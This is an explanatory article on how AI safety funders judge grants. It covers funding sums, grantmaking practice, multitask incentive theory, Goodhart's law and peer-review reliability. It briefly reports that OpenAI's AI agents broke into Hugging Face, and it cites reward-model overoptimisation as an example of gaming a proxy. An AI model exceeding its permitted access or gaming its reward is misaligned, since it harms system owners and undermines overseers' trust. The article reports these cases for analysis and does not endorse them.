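# Evaluating AI safety research, field-building and advocacy: measurable outputs and subjective judgement

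## What funders want to know and why it is hard to observe

AI safety is research and public action that aims to stop advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including catastrophes that would kill very large numbers of people or end human control over the future. AI companies employ some of the people in the field, but many of the others depend on grants, so a fairly small number of funders decide which research groups, courses, shared offices and campaigns can exist.

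Those funders pay for four kinds of work. Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Open Philanthropy cited the risk of "misaligned" systems as a reason to fund it in its 2025 *Request for Proposals*. Field-building helps people enter AI safety or become more effective in it, through fellowships, courses and career advice. Community work means running local groups, shared offices, forums and events whose benefit comes through the people who use them. Advocacy tries to change what lawmakers, companies or the public do about AI. These categories overlap. For example, Constellation, a centre in Berkeley, houses other organisations and also runs a fellowship.

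Funders of AI safety research, field-building and advocacy want to know how much a given sum lowers the chance of catastrophe. Nobody can observe that, so they reason from things they can observe, such as papers, careers and the opinions of people they trust.

### The funders and their money

The largest funder by a wide margin is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a September 2026 post, reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its team for field-building, which it calls capacity-building,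 has 11 staff and gave away over $150 million in 2025, according to Asya Bergal, a member of the team.

The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest for people who seek or give money in the field, compares Coefficient with the other philanthropic funders. Its figures are often best guesses based on public information.

| Funder | What it is | 2025 ($m) | Expected 2026 ($m) | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
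| Coefficient Giving | Foundation; finds most grants through its own research | 400 | 1,000 | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors, with some funds of its own | 60 | 350 | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 | 2 |
| Macroscopic | Swiss non-profit that makes grants and investments | 30 | 100 | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Runs grant rounds with the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | 35 | 30 | 8 |
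| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Lightcone Commons | Platform, new in 2026, on which several funders share evaluators | 0 | 20 | 2 |
| Manifund | Open platform on which individual regrantors choose projects | 6 | 6 | 1 |

The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects, has shrunk. The bulletin estimates it at about $3 million and notes that it has not published a payout report in a long time. The bulletin's estimates for all funders total roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, with some double counting where one funder gives through another.

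Even these sums are uncertain. The bulletin's $400 million for Coefficient comes from adding up grants on a public website, while Coefficient's own $351 million covers a list of programmes that may leave out part of its policy work. The 2026 figure for Longview is double the six-month increase in a running total on its website. The bulletin's figure for the OpenAI Foundation depends on a guess about what share of a larger budget would go to safety. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reported at least $1 billion of planned giving for the year, spread over life sciences, jobs, community programmes and "AI resilience". That last category includes the safety of young users and defences against natural epidemics as well as the safety of models.

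Governments also fund this work. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, employs researchers and makes grants to outside ones. As a public body, it must account for its spending in ways that a private foundation does not.

Much more funding may come. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, uses a model to project that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy of all kinds if OpenAI and Anthropic list on the stock market (Stan, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, 2026). Anthropic has since listed (Chen, *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, 2026).

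### What grantmakers do

Grantmakers recommend or decide grants, usually with someone else's money. Julian Hazell did this for two and a half years on Coefficient's AI governance team. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026), he guesses, based on twenty minutes' work, that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants full-time. Each would then direct tens of millions of dollars a year.

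Part of a grantmaker's job is what Hazell calls passive grantmaking, which means investigating proposals that arrive and writing recommendations for senior colleagues. The grantmaker usually has options beyond yes or no, such as asking for a different budget, suggesting a hire, or making the second half of the money conditional on milestones. In active grantmaking, the grantmaker decides that some organisation ought to exist, writes up the idea and looks for a founder. About a third of Hazell's time went on other work, such as advice to grantees, internal memos and introductions. Active grantmaking makes evaluation harder because the person who judges the project has also helped to invent it.

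Staff time is the scarce resource. Hazell regularly saw Coefficient reject plausible proposals, or leave them in the queue, because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. When Open Philanthropy opened a standing call for AI governance proposals, it warned that it might have to pause the call for lack of staff. It later paused the call, which Hazell says was partly to free grantmakers for active work. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has served three times as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025) that he had put in far more than the required hours and still could not seriously investigate every promising application, so he relied on heuristics.

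Coefficient has responded to the shortage by investigating each grant less. A typical grant now needs active approval from one person besides the lead investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute that will draw mathematicians into AI safety. So funders need evidence that a few people can absorb quickly.

### From a grant to a lower risk

ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), a fellowship in which newcomers do research under experienced AI safety researchers, shows how evidence becomes scarcer at later stages. In 2019 Coefficient Giving granted $250,000 to what was then a side project of some students linked to a Stanford initiative, according to Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

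An *output* is something a project directly produces that people can count or test. The earliest outputs of MATS were the five fellows in its first cohort. The programme now runs cohorts of around 100 and admits 4 to 7 per cent of applicants. Its staff know these numbers on the day a cohort starts. Papers follow, some within months and others after a year or two. They are public, so outsiders can count them straight away. It takes longer to find out whether a result is right, and longer still to find out whether anyone needs it.

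An *outcome* is a change in the world that follows from outputs. For example, MATS reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni now work full time in AI safety and security. Measuring this means tracing people for years after they leave. Another outcome would be a developer adopting a technique, such as a new way of monitoring its models, after reading a fellow's paper. Outsiders might learn of that from the company's published safety documents, or might never learn of it, and the engineers may not know which of twenty papers persuaded them.

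Some outcomes are easy to observe but hard to attribute to a single funder. Marius Hobbhahn began AI safety research on the side in 2022 with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, went through MATS in early 2023, and then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. The fund and the backers of MATS can each truthfully list Apollo among their successes.

*Impact* is the difference a project makes to the final goal, which here is a lower chance of catastrophe from AI. No one will ever observe this difference.

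Funders also need to compare each of these steps with the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened without the project or grant. Suppose 80 of a fellowship's 100 alumni later work in the field. The fellowship added 10 people if 70 of them would have got there anyway, but 60 people if only 20 would have. The programme would report 80 per cent in both cases.

Funders cannot see impact, so they use a *proxy measure*, a quantity they can observe instead. One example is the share of alumni in the field. Coefficient also describes its own dollar figures as "a proxy" for how many good opportunities it is finding.

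A fellowship's impact can be written as the number of people it adds, times the useful work each of them adds, times the risk removed by each unit of work. The first term is the measurable one. If a careful survey fixes the number of people to within ten per cent, but informed people differ by a factor of a hundred over the last term, the estimate of impact is still uncertain by about a factor of a hundred. The survey can still help a funder rank two fellowships that train people for much the same research, because the last term is common to both and cancels. No term cancels when a funder compares a fellowship with a lobbying group, so the uncertainty about risk removed remains.

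### Five obstacles

Funders cannot observe the final result because it is a change in a probability. Suppose a grant cuts the chance of catastrophe from 10 per cent to 9.99 per cent. The chance that all goes well is then 90.01 per cent with the grant and 90 per cent without it. A funder who sees things go well learns almost nothing about the grant, because that outcome was almost equally likely without it. The results are easier to estimate in some other causes that Coefficient funds. Berger's letter lists over 100,000 lives saved under global health, and under AI safety it lists support for people and organisations that went on to do "field-defining work". The global health figure is an estimate of impact backed by clinical evidence, while the AI safety entry describes outputs and outcomes and gives an opinion of their quality.

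Results can also take years to appear. The letter that presents the first MATS grant as a success came seven years after the grant. A funder who checked on the programme early would have had only a handful of fellows to count. Berger says that many of Coefficient's best grantees did not look promising at the start. Yet Coefficient is hurrying because it thinks that transformative AI, meaning AI that remakes society on the scale of an industrial revolution, could arrive within a few years. If it is right, much of the evidence about grants made in 2026 will come too late to guide anyone.

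Funders do not know what would have happened without their support, and sometimes the person they supported does not know either. Bergal quotes someone who credits a Coefficient career grant and a governance fellowship with launching their career, but who says they would probably have reached AI governance anyway. The programmes made them useful much sooner. A tally of career changes would record one person gained, although the funders had bought only some months or years of that person's time. Funders also do not know whether another funder would have paid instead. If Coefficient had refused a grant, Longview or the Survival and Flourishing Fund might have made it, and such overlap between funders should become more common as more money enters the field.

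Funding for AI safety may do more harm than good. People trained to study the failures of AI models also learn a good deal about building better ones, and those who join AI companies may end up speeding up AI capabilities. The most prominent possible example of such harm is the $30 million that Tuna and Moskovitz gave to OpenAI's non-profit through their foundation in 2017, when, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*, the lab professed a strong focus on safety. OpenAI went on to become one of the leaders in the race to build more capable systems. The money may have bought safety-minded people some early influence, or it may mostly have helped to start the race, and counting OpenAI's outputs could not show which.

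Whole lines of research can attract the same doubt. Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, complained that job and funding incentives work against ambitious research, and thanked people who had tried it and failed. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a technical safety group, replied that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to read the internal workings of a neural network, had probably been bad for AI safety overall because of what its researchers could have done instead. Plenty of researchers would disagree with him, and the large number of papers on the subject has not settled the question.

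The last obstacle is that donors have to trust people whose work they cannot check. Tuna and Moskovitz rely on Coefficient's executives, who rely on a grantmaker who knows the area, who relies on what an applicant chooses to disclose. Hazell says the most impressive wins he knows of are too sensitive to describe, so he can only say "trust me bro". He also warns that some applicants try to mislead, though he met fewer of them than he expected. Longview sends the reports on its private funds only to donors. Its post *join 2000 people donating through the ecf* explains that this lets it support confidential projects, which is a reasonable justification, but it means that nobody else can inspect the reports.

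Independent observers are also scarce. The career guide *Grantmaking for AI safety*, published by 80,000 Hours, opens by disclosing that Coefficient is 80,000 Hours' main funder and the author's former employer. Berger discloses in his letter that his wife joined MATS's staff in December 2025. It was right to disclose these ties, but doing so only warns readers and doesn't provide an independent assessor.

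Some of these ties are to AI companies. Tuna and Moskovitz moved their stake in Anthropic, worth an estimated $500 million in late 2025, into a non-profit vehicle, partly to dispel the appearance of a conflict of interest. Redwood Research is one of two groups that OpenAI brought in after its AI agents broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face. Stan points out that Redwood depends on Coefficient's money, and that the next wave of such funding depends on AI companies' valuations. Chen asks how much of the field's funding would remain if those valuations fell by 80 per cent.

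### How the obstacles fall on each kind of work

Alignment research produces the outputs that outsiders can check most easily, because another team can rerun an experiment or go through a proof. It is harder to tell whether a correct result is relevant to the systems that will actually be dangerous, and whether it helps capabilities more than safety. Delay, an unobservable final result and uncertainty about whether the work helps or harms are all major obstacles to evaluating it.

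Field-building outputs are easy to count, but the main problem is estimating what would have happened without the program. A selective fellowship admits the people most likely to have succeeded without it. Comparisons with direct work are also inconclusive. Shlegeris told Bergal that MATS and Redwood represent two philosophies of how to get more safety research done, and that he finds it very unclear which is better, though MATS looks at least competitive.

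The counterfactual problem is worse for community work, because its benefits depend on many people. Bergal describes a man who went to a retreat in the San Francisco area, expecting to stay for three days. Someone he talked to there offered him a teaching post at a machine-learning bootcamp, and he stayed for six weeks. The teaching led to an internship at Redwood, where he got to know the person who later offered him a job. The retreat's attendance sheet would have recorded only his name. Without any one of the retreat, the bootcamp or the internship, he might have ended up elsewhere, so any division of the credit among them is arbitrary. Bergal also thinks that events can change careers without being especially well made. If she is right, even an accurate score for an event's quality would be a poor measure of its value.

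Unlike research and field-building, advocacy often has public, dated outcomes, such as a legislature passing or rejecting a bill. But dozens of groups may have lobbied on the same bill, and a campaign can provoke opposition or win a bad law, so it is hard to tell what would have happened without a particular group or whether its effect was good. Funders also have to rely more on trust, because a lawmaker's aide who changed a clause after a private conversation seldom wants that published. This probably explains why the grantmaker who had to ask for trust was one who worked on policy.

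### Measures and judgement

The case for measurable outputs is partly that they are fairer to outsiders. An applicant with no friends among the funders can see what counts, and a donor can notice when a programme's results decline. Measures also take up little of grantmakers' time. The case for judgement is that the important facts often can't be measured, especially when a project is new. Nobody could have picked out MATS in 2019 by its outputs. Somebody judged that the students were worth $250,000, and Coefficient considers the grant a success, although one success doesn't show how many similar grants failed.

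Merit-based criteria, a related but separate idea, are standards that a funder sets in advance, bases on the quality of the work, and applies to every applicant regardless of their personal ties or views. They need not be numerical. A panel that reads proposals against a written guide uses merit-based criteria but also a great deal of judgement. Such criteria suit an open call like Open Philanthropy's for AI governance, which was open to academics, non-profits, companies and individuals. They suit active grantmaking much less well, because a grantmaker who designs a project and recruits a founder for it has no pool of applicants to compare.

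Measurement also requires judgement, since someone has to choose what to count and how much each thing is worth. Lightcone Commons invites funders to defer to evaluators "with strong track records", but a track record in this field is a list of past grants plus someone's opinion of how they turned out. Scott Alexander, a blogger who also makes grants, tried to make such opinions explicit in *Open Thread 456* (October 2026). He asked people who know the field to weight about 80 possible AI safety accomplishments, for a model that might one day automate parts of grantmaking. He also asked them to predict his own answers, so that he could separate real differences of worldview from noise in the choice of numbers.

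Once the weights are set, anyone can calculate a score, but the weights are still opinions. Critics can challenge them one at a time, which is hard to do with a grantmaker's overall impression. Applicants can see the weights too, and a measure tends to become a worse indicator of what it stood for once funders use it to select or reward people, which is known as Goodhart's law.

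## What incentive theory predicts when only some work can be measured

Economists' explanation for part of Goodhart's law came from asking why firms tie pay to results far less than the standard theory of the 1980s predicted. That theory assumed each worker had a single task. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, answered that most jobs contain several tasks, and that rewarding one draws attention away from the rest.

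Their main example was a proposal to pay schoolteachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills tested. Either side could be right, depending on facts specified in the model. The same reasoning applies to a fellowship or a lobbying group whose next grant depends on a count of its outputs.

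### The multitask model

A *principal* pays for work and an *agent* does it. They may be a foundation and a grantee, or a director and a member of staff. The agent chooses how much effort, $t_1$ and $t_2$, to put into each of two tasks. $C(t_1,t_2)$ is the burden of these efforts on the agent, in fatigue and lost time, and $B(t_1,t_2)$ is their value to the principal.

The principal cannot see effort, only a signal for each task, which is effort plus random error:

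$$x_i = t_i + \varepsilon_i$$

The error has variance $\sigma_i^2$. This is close to zero for something like the number of fellows in a cohort, and infinite for a task that nobody can measure. The principal pays

$$w = \beta + \alpha_1 x_1 + \alpha_2 x_2$$

where $\beta$ is a fixed sum and each $\alpha_i$ is the reward for one more unit on that task's measure. A grant is not a wage, but the prospect of renewal acts like one. If the staff of a fellowship believe that more recruits will bring a larger grant next year, they face a positive $\alpha$ on recruits even if nobody has written it down.

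When the two errors are independent, the agent's payoff is

$$\beta + \alpha_1 t_1 + \alpha_2 t_2 - C(t_1,t_2) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,r\,(\alpha_1^2\sigma_1^2 + \alpha_2^2\sigma_2^2)$$

The last term is the risk premium, the compensation that an agent with risk aversion $r$ requires because their pay varies with random error. The principal chooses the rates that maximise the joint gain, which is $B$ minus $C$ minus the risk premium, given that the agent will then choose the efforts that suit them best. The fixed sum $\beta$ doesn't affect the choice of rates because it only divides the gain between them.

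Because the cost of effort rises ever faster, the agent stops adding effort at a definite point, and diminishing returns in $B$ make the principal want a mix of tasks. Normally distributed errors and a constant dislike of risk reduce the compensation the agent needs for bearing risk to a single term. Holmstrom and Milgrom had proved in an earlier paper that the straight-line pay rule is best if the agent works continuously and can watch the results build up. They thought this suited pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, but it suits a research grant with a seven-year wait for results much less well.

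They also assumed that people enjoy work up to some limit, so a fixed wage still buys effort. This seems right for AI safety, where many people took their jobs because they worry about catastrophe. The principal in their model need not observe $B$ at all. By contrast, *Learning Under Moral Hazard with Instrumental Regression and Generalized Method of Moments* (2024) describes a principal who sees the realised benefit, with some noise, and can learn from it when setting the next contract. AI safety funders never see the benefit they care about, so they cannot find the right $\alpha$ by trial and error.

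If neither task affects the cost of the other, the best reward for each is

$$\alpha_i = \frac{B_i}{1 + r\,C_{ii}\,\sigma_i^2}$$

Here $B_i$ is the value of a little more effort on task $i$, and $C_{ii}$ is the rate at which the marginal cost of that effort rises. The principal should offer weaker rewards for tasks with noisier measures, and can set each reward rate without considering the other task.

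That changes when the tasks compete for the agent's time and nobody can measure task 2. The best reward for task 1 becomes

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\,\sigma_1^2\,(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})}$$

The new quantity, $C_{12}$, is how much more effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other. Suppose a little more of either task is worth 1, $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ are both 1, and the measure of task 1 is perfect. The formula then reduces to $\alpha_1 = 1 - C_{12}$. The best reward is 1 if the tasks do not interact, 0.5 if $C_{12}$ is 0.5, and zero if an hour on one task is an hour lost to the other. So even with a perfect measure of recruiting, a funder can do best by not rewarding it. If the tasks help each other, $C_{12}$ is negative and the reward should be larger than 1. This might happen if mentors learn from recruiting interviews what newcomers find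 hard.

Holmstrom and Milgrom proved a stronger result for a builder who renovates a house. The owner can check whether the work finishes on time but cannot measure care or helpful advice, and the job is worthless without them. The best contract then contains no reward for punctuality, even if the builder is indifferent to risk. In this model, the builder doesn't mind which task the hours go to, so any reward for punctuality, however small, moves all of them there. With no reward, the builder is willing to divide the time as the owner asks.

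The cited evidence comes from commerce. Among makers of electronic components, the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own salespeople or used independent ones was how hard its managers found it to measure an individual's sales. Franchisees of McDonald's and Burger King keep at least 90 per cent of sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus. In the model, this is because franchisees own the restaurant's long-term value, so a strong reward for this month's sales will not tempt them to run it down. These facts show which contracts firms chose, but concluding that they chose well requires a further assumption.

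### A manager with forty hours

Suppose a fellowship manager splits 40 hours a week between recruiting, which the funder measures, and mentoring, which nobody measures. Let the value of the week be the square root of the product of the hours spent on each. The week then has no value if either task gets no time, because the fellowship needs both well-chosen fellows and good mentoring to achieve anything.

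| Situation | Recruiting hours | Mentoring hours | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-working manager, no reward | 20 | 20 | 20.0 |
| Hard-working manager, reward for recruits | 35 | 5 | 13.2 |
| Slack manager, no reward | 10 | 10 | 10.0 |
| Slack manager, reward for recruits | 25 | 5 | 11.2 |

The best use of 40 hours is to split them evenly between the two tasks. A reward that shifts the split to 35 hours on recruiting and 5 on the other task raises recruiting by 75 per cent but cuts value by about a third. If the manager was putting only 10 hours into each task, the reward adds 10 hours of recruiting and moves another 5 over from the other task, so value rises by 12 per cent.

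The funder sees more recruiting in both cases. The increase is larger for the slack manager, at 150 per cent, but the funder cannot tell from the count which kind of manager produced it. To find out, someone has to judge how the manager was working beforehand.

The gain from rewarding a slack manager is also easily lost. With 25 hours of recruiting, value falls back to 10 if mentoring drops to 4 hours, and below that the reward does harm. In the strict version of the model, where hours are interchangeable and the manager has no preference between tasks, mentoring would drop to zero and so would value. Something else must keep the manager mentoring, most likely concern for the fellows. *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (2018) includes this kind of motive in a multitask model by giving each agent two sources of satisfaction, one from contributing to the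 real goal and one from scoring well on the proxy. How far the agent's work shifts towards the proxy depends on the relative strength of the two.

Rewards can also correct a poor division of time without adding hours. A manager who loves mentoring and spends 35 hours on it, leaving 5 for recruiting, produces a value of 13.2. A modest reward for recruits that moves the split to 20 and 20 raises the value to 20. In this model, counting does damage when people were already dividing their time well, but it can help when they were not.

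### Four ways a measure fails

The multitask model doesn't cover choosing among applicants, which is most of what a grantmaker does. A measure can mislead at that stage even if no applicant changes their behaviour. The economist Charles Goodhart originally remarked in 1975, about British monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that people had been calling Goodhart's law.

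**Regressional Goodhart** comes from ordinary error. Suppose a panel's score for a proposal, $M$, equals its true quality, $G$, plus noise that averages zero. Proposals with very high scores tend to be good, but they also tend to have been lucky. If quality and noise both follow normal distributions and the average is $\mu$, then

$$E[G \mid M=m] - \mu = \rho\,(m-\mu), \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

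A proposal's expected quality equals the average plus $\rho$ times the difference between its score and the average. Here $\rho$ is the score's *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in quality. If the average is 60 and reliability is 0.4, a proposal that scores 90 has an expected quality of 72. The funder should still choose it over one that scores 70, but should expect its quality to be lower than its score. A funder who forgets this may conclude a year later that a high-scoring grantee has declined, when the first score was too high.

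*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this form of Goodhart's law the easiest to beat, since one can "just use Bayes", which here means shrinking every score towards the average. This leaves the ranking unchanged if all the scores are equally reliable, but can change it if reliability differs. Suppose the average is 60. A newcomer's proposal that scores 90 with a reliability of 0.4 has an expected quality of 72, while an established group's proposal that scores 80 with a reliability of 0.8 has an expected quality of 76. This is a respectable statistical reason to prefer familiar applicants, but it will work against talented outsiders unless the funder pays for better information about them. Shrinking also does not recover the information lost to noise, and in that sense Manheim and Garrabrant are right that nobody can avoid this failure.

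That formula assumes a normal distribution, under which a higher score always means higher expected quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the result depends on how often very large errors occur. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which pushing a measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. Long-tailed errors favour the strong law. AI safety funders have reason to worry about this, because projects that look excellent may turn out to have sped up dangerous capabilities.

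**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when people use a measure to select cases unlike those in which they first saw it track their goal. Suppose that among research groups publishing two to six papers per person each year, the more productive ones also do better work. A funder then picks a group that publishes thirty per person. That group probably works differently, perhaps by splitting each result into many thin papers, and experience with ordinary groups is no guide to its quality. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish this kind of change of regime from a simpler error, in which the funder fits a straight line to a relationship that was always curved. Shrinking the score by a constant would not correct either error.

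**Causal Goodhart** arises when the funder intervenes to raise the measure. Suppose that abler fellows write more papers and get more research jobs, so that papers predict jobs. A funder who notices the pattern pays a fellowship to get every fellow's name on a paper. Fellows then have more papers but get no more jobs, because being added to an author list does not make them more able. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a similar case in language model training. A scoring model learns to favour long answers because informative answers tend to be long, and selecting by its scores then yields longer answers that are no better. This failure was expected to look like regressional Goodhart in the paper's data, and a funder who sees disappointing results would have the same trouble telling the two apart.

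A funder who fully understands the causes can also produce this failure. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a builder who puts up so many windmills that the wind changes. In AI safety, a funder might see that researchers who move to Berkeley get a lot from chance conversations, and pay for hundreds more to move. The newcomers would change the small community that made those conversations useful, so a moderate programme might do more good than a very large one.

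**Adversarial Goodhart** requires another party with its own aims, but it can happen without any promise of reward. For example, a research group that mainly wants to build more capable models might learn that a funder favours proposals with an impressive demonstration. The group then picks ideas that both serve its own aim and would demonstrate well. Although a good demonstration may be unrelated to the group's aim across all possible projects, the two are connected among the projects the funder supports, because the group selected for both. The funder therefore pays for work that the group wanted to do anyway.

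When a funder rewards a measurable output, people may produce it in ways that defeat the funder's purpose. This is called the cobra effect, after a perhaps legendary bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. A fellowship paid for each graduate employed in AI safety could hire its own graduates for three months. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) retells an example from economics in which a garage rewards its mechanics for completed repairs, and they tell customers that sound cars need work. A funder who paid an evaluation group for each dangerous behaviour it found in a model would similarly tempt the group to overdiagnose.

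These schemes are extreme, and most gaming is probably milder. *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard* (2020) distinguishes productive effort from "window dressing", which improves the observed result but adds no value. In its model, the agent's earnings depend on what a market believes after seeing a rating, rather than on a contract written by a single principal. A grantee with several possible funders is in a similar position. It has reason to polish its annual report even if no funder sets a target, because all of them will read it.

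### Which work can anyone see?

In his 1989 book *Bureaucracy*, the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted government agencies by whether managers can see an agency's outputs and whether they can see its outcomes. By outputs he meant the work staff do each day, even if it produces nothing that can be counted. The two questions give four types of organisation, and the last column below places one kind of AI safety project in each.

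| Type | Daily work visible? | Outcome visible? | Public example | AI safety example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Yes | Yes | Tax office | Benchmark team |
| Procedural | Yes | No | Army in peacetime | Fellowship |
| Craft | No | Yes | Army at war | Advocacy group |
| Coping | No | No | Police patrol | Community space |

A benchmark is a standard set of tests for AI models. Others can inspect the test items a team produces, and anyone can see whether developers start to use the benchmark. The team therefore belongs with the production agencies if the outcome being judged is adoption. But adoption does not establish safety, and some safety benchmarks mostly measure general capability.

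A fellowship's funder can see it admit a cohort, run seminars and pay stipends, but can't see the outcome that matters, which is its counterfactual effect on careers. Some of the work is also hard to judge, because an outsider can't easily tell a good conversation between mentor and fellow from a bad one. An advocacy group does much of its work in private meetings, but a legislature's amendments are public. In a community space, neither the work nor the outcome is visible, as in Bergal's story of the retreat.

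These placements depend on what "visible" means. Resh and Cho (2019), in *Revisiting James Q. Wilson's Bureaucracy*, coded more than 20,000 objectives that federal agencies stated between 2000 and 2012. They counted an objective as observable only if the agency's own programmes could achieve it directly, without depending on other actors or on social and economic conditions. By that stricter test, an advocacy group moves from craft to coping, because many groups lobby on the same bill. Resh and Cho found, as Wilson had expected, that political appointments lowered performance in craft and production agencies. This finding supports the idea that observability affects how an organisation should be run, but it concerns leadership and does not test rewards for measured outputs.

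Wilson (1993), in *The Problem of Defining Agency Success*, discussed the police, whose work is the hardest kind to measure. Crime can rise or fall for reasons that have little to do with policing, so departments turn to proxies such as response times and arrest rates, which describe what officers do and may have no relation to public order. He thought the search for better city-wide statistics was doomed and proposed small measures tied to particular problems. A department would choose a neighbourhood with a disorderly park or a bar with frequent brawls and assess it before and after intervening, for instance by paying a resident to count drug dealers at set hours or by telephoning households. He also wanted police captains to spend much of their time in these neighbourhoods, watching and talking to people.

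A funder of community spaces could take the same approach. Total attendance is the equivalent of the arrest rate. A smaller question, such as whether newcomers at one office know anyone they could ask for technical help, is easier to check before and after a change. The office can influence whether they do, though the answer would not show the office's effect on catastrophic risk.

### Where counting should help and where it should distort

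If the model is right, counts should work best where they capture most of the valuable work. Teams that build benchmarks or rerun other people's experiments are closest to this case. But counts don't measure how well even these teams choose what to test, so rewarding the number of benchmarks should produce many that nobody needs. Counts should also help when a grantee is making little effort or has neglected the thing being counted, such as a course that has never tracked how many people finish.

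Strong targets are likely to do the most harm in community work and advocacy. An office manager can double attendance with free lunches and open invitations, but the researchers who came for each other's company may then stay at home. If an advocacy group's funding is renewed based on how many meetings it holds, it will meet junior aides who have no influence. If renewal depends on bills passed, the group has a reason to prefer weak bills that nobody opposes. Strong targets may also set colleagues against each other. *Structural versus Allocative Inefficiency Across Organizational Settings* (2026) argues that adding incentives to an organisation with several objectives systematically increases internal conflict, which would explain why high effort and repeated reforms can bring so little net gain.

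Besides weakening the reward, funders can measure the neglected task better or divide the work. A few unannounced interviews with fellows about their mentors would make a recruiting target less dangerous, because the funder would notice if the manager neglected mentoring. On dividing the work, Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when a principal can split many small tasks between two agents who work different amounts, one agent should get all the tasks that are easy to measure and the other should get the rest. For example, one organisation could recruit for several fellowships and be judged on how many people it recruits, while mentors elsewhere draw fixed salaries. Dividing the work fails if the same person must do both tasks, as when a researcher can always write faster by checking less.

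Funders can also restrict a grantee's other activities. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the harder it is to measure the main job, the more outside activities the principal should forbid. They see the rigid rules of bureaucracies as a sensible response to that difficulty. A funder who pays for a year of exploratory research might reasonably bar the researcher from consulting for AI companies. A prize for solving a stated mathematical problem needs no such rule, because mathematicians can check the proof and it doesn't matter how the winner spent the rest of the year.

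A funder who goes through old records, compiled before anyone knew they would count, faces regressional and extremal errors but little gaming. Once applicants know the measure, they can work towards it, so the same number should be less informative in the second funding round than in the first. This counts against publishing criteria in advance, which helps outsiders but also makes gaming easier.

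## How well grantmakers' judgement has held up when checked

A funder that keeps its criteria private to prevent gaming asks everyone else to trust its judgement. Outsiders can check that judgement by giving the same work to a second set of judges, or by waiting to see how the chosen work turns out. The largest checks come from public science funding and machine-learning conferences. The checks on AI safety funders are much smaller, and the funders or people with ties to them often did the checking.

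### When a second panel judges the same work

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, chooses its grants by peer review. A few scientists score each application, and a panel then discusses the better ones. The records are confidential, so Elizabeth Pier and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin-Madison simulated the process with experienced NIH reviewers and 25 real applications. They found no agreement between reviewers who scored the same application. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (2018) reports that each reviewer was internally consistent, but reviewers differed in how they turned a given number of weaknesses into a score.

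Discussion increased agreement within grant review panels but not between them. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when reviewers agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. Before the four panels met, alpha among individual reviewers was 0.08. Afterwards it was 0.67 within panels and −0.05 between them. If three grantmakers agree after a long meeting, a donor still doesn't know whether three others would have agreed with them.

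The finding of zero agreement can be explained by the choice of applications, all 25 of which had won NIH funding, either at once or after revision. When applications hardly differ in quality, reliability is low because the scores have few real differences to reflect. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, looked at complete sets of applications, including weak ones: 72 that the American Institute of Biological Sciences had reviewed and a sample of 2,076 from the NIH. Reliability was above 0.6 in both. When they kept only the best applications, estimates of zero became quite likely. Pier's finding that reviewers could not rank good proposals therefore doesn't show that reviewers cannot tell good proposals from bad ones.

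Reliability also depends on how many people read each application. If one reviewer's score has reliability $R_1$, the average of $n$ independent reviewers has reliability

$$R_n = \frac{n R_1}{1+(n-1)R_1}$$

At the Austrian Science Fund, the reliability of a single reviewer's score ($R_1$) was 0.26, so two reviewers would give 0.41 and three would give 0.51. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, calculate that funders with typical values of $R_1$ would need between 6 and 15 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, the usual threshold for good reliability. A typical Coefficient Giving grant needs a second approval, but the approver starts from the investigator's case, so the two judgements are not independent.

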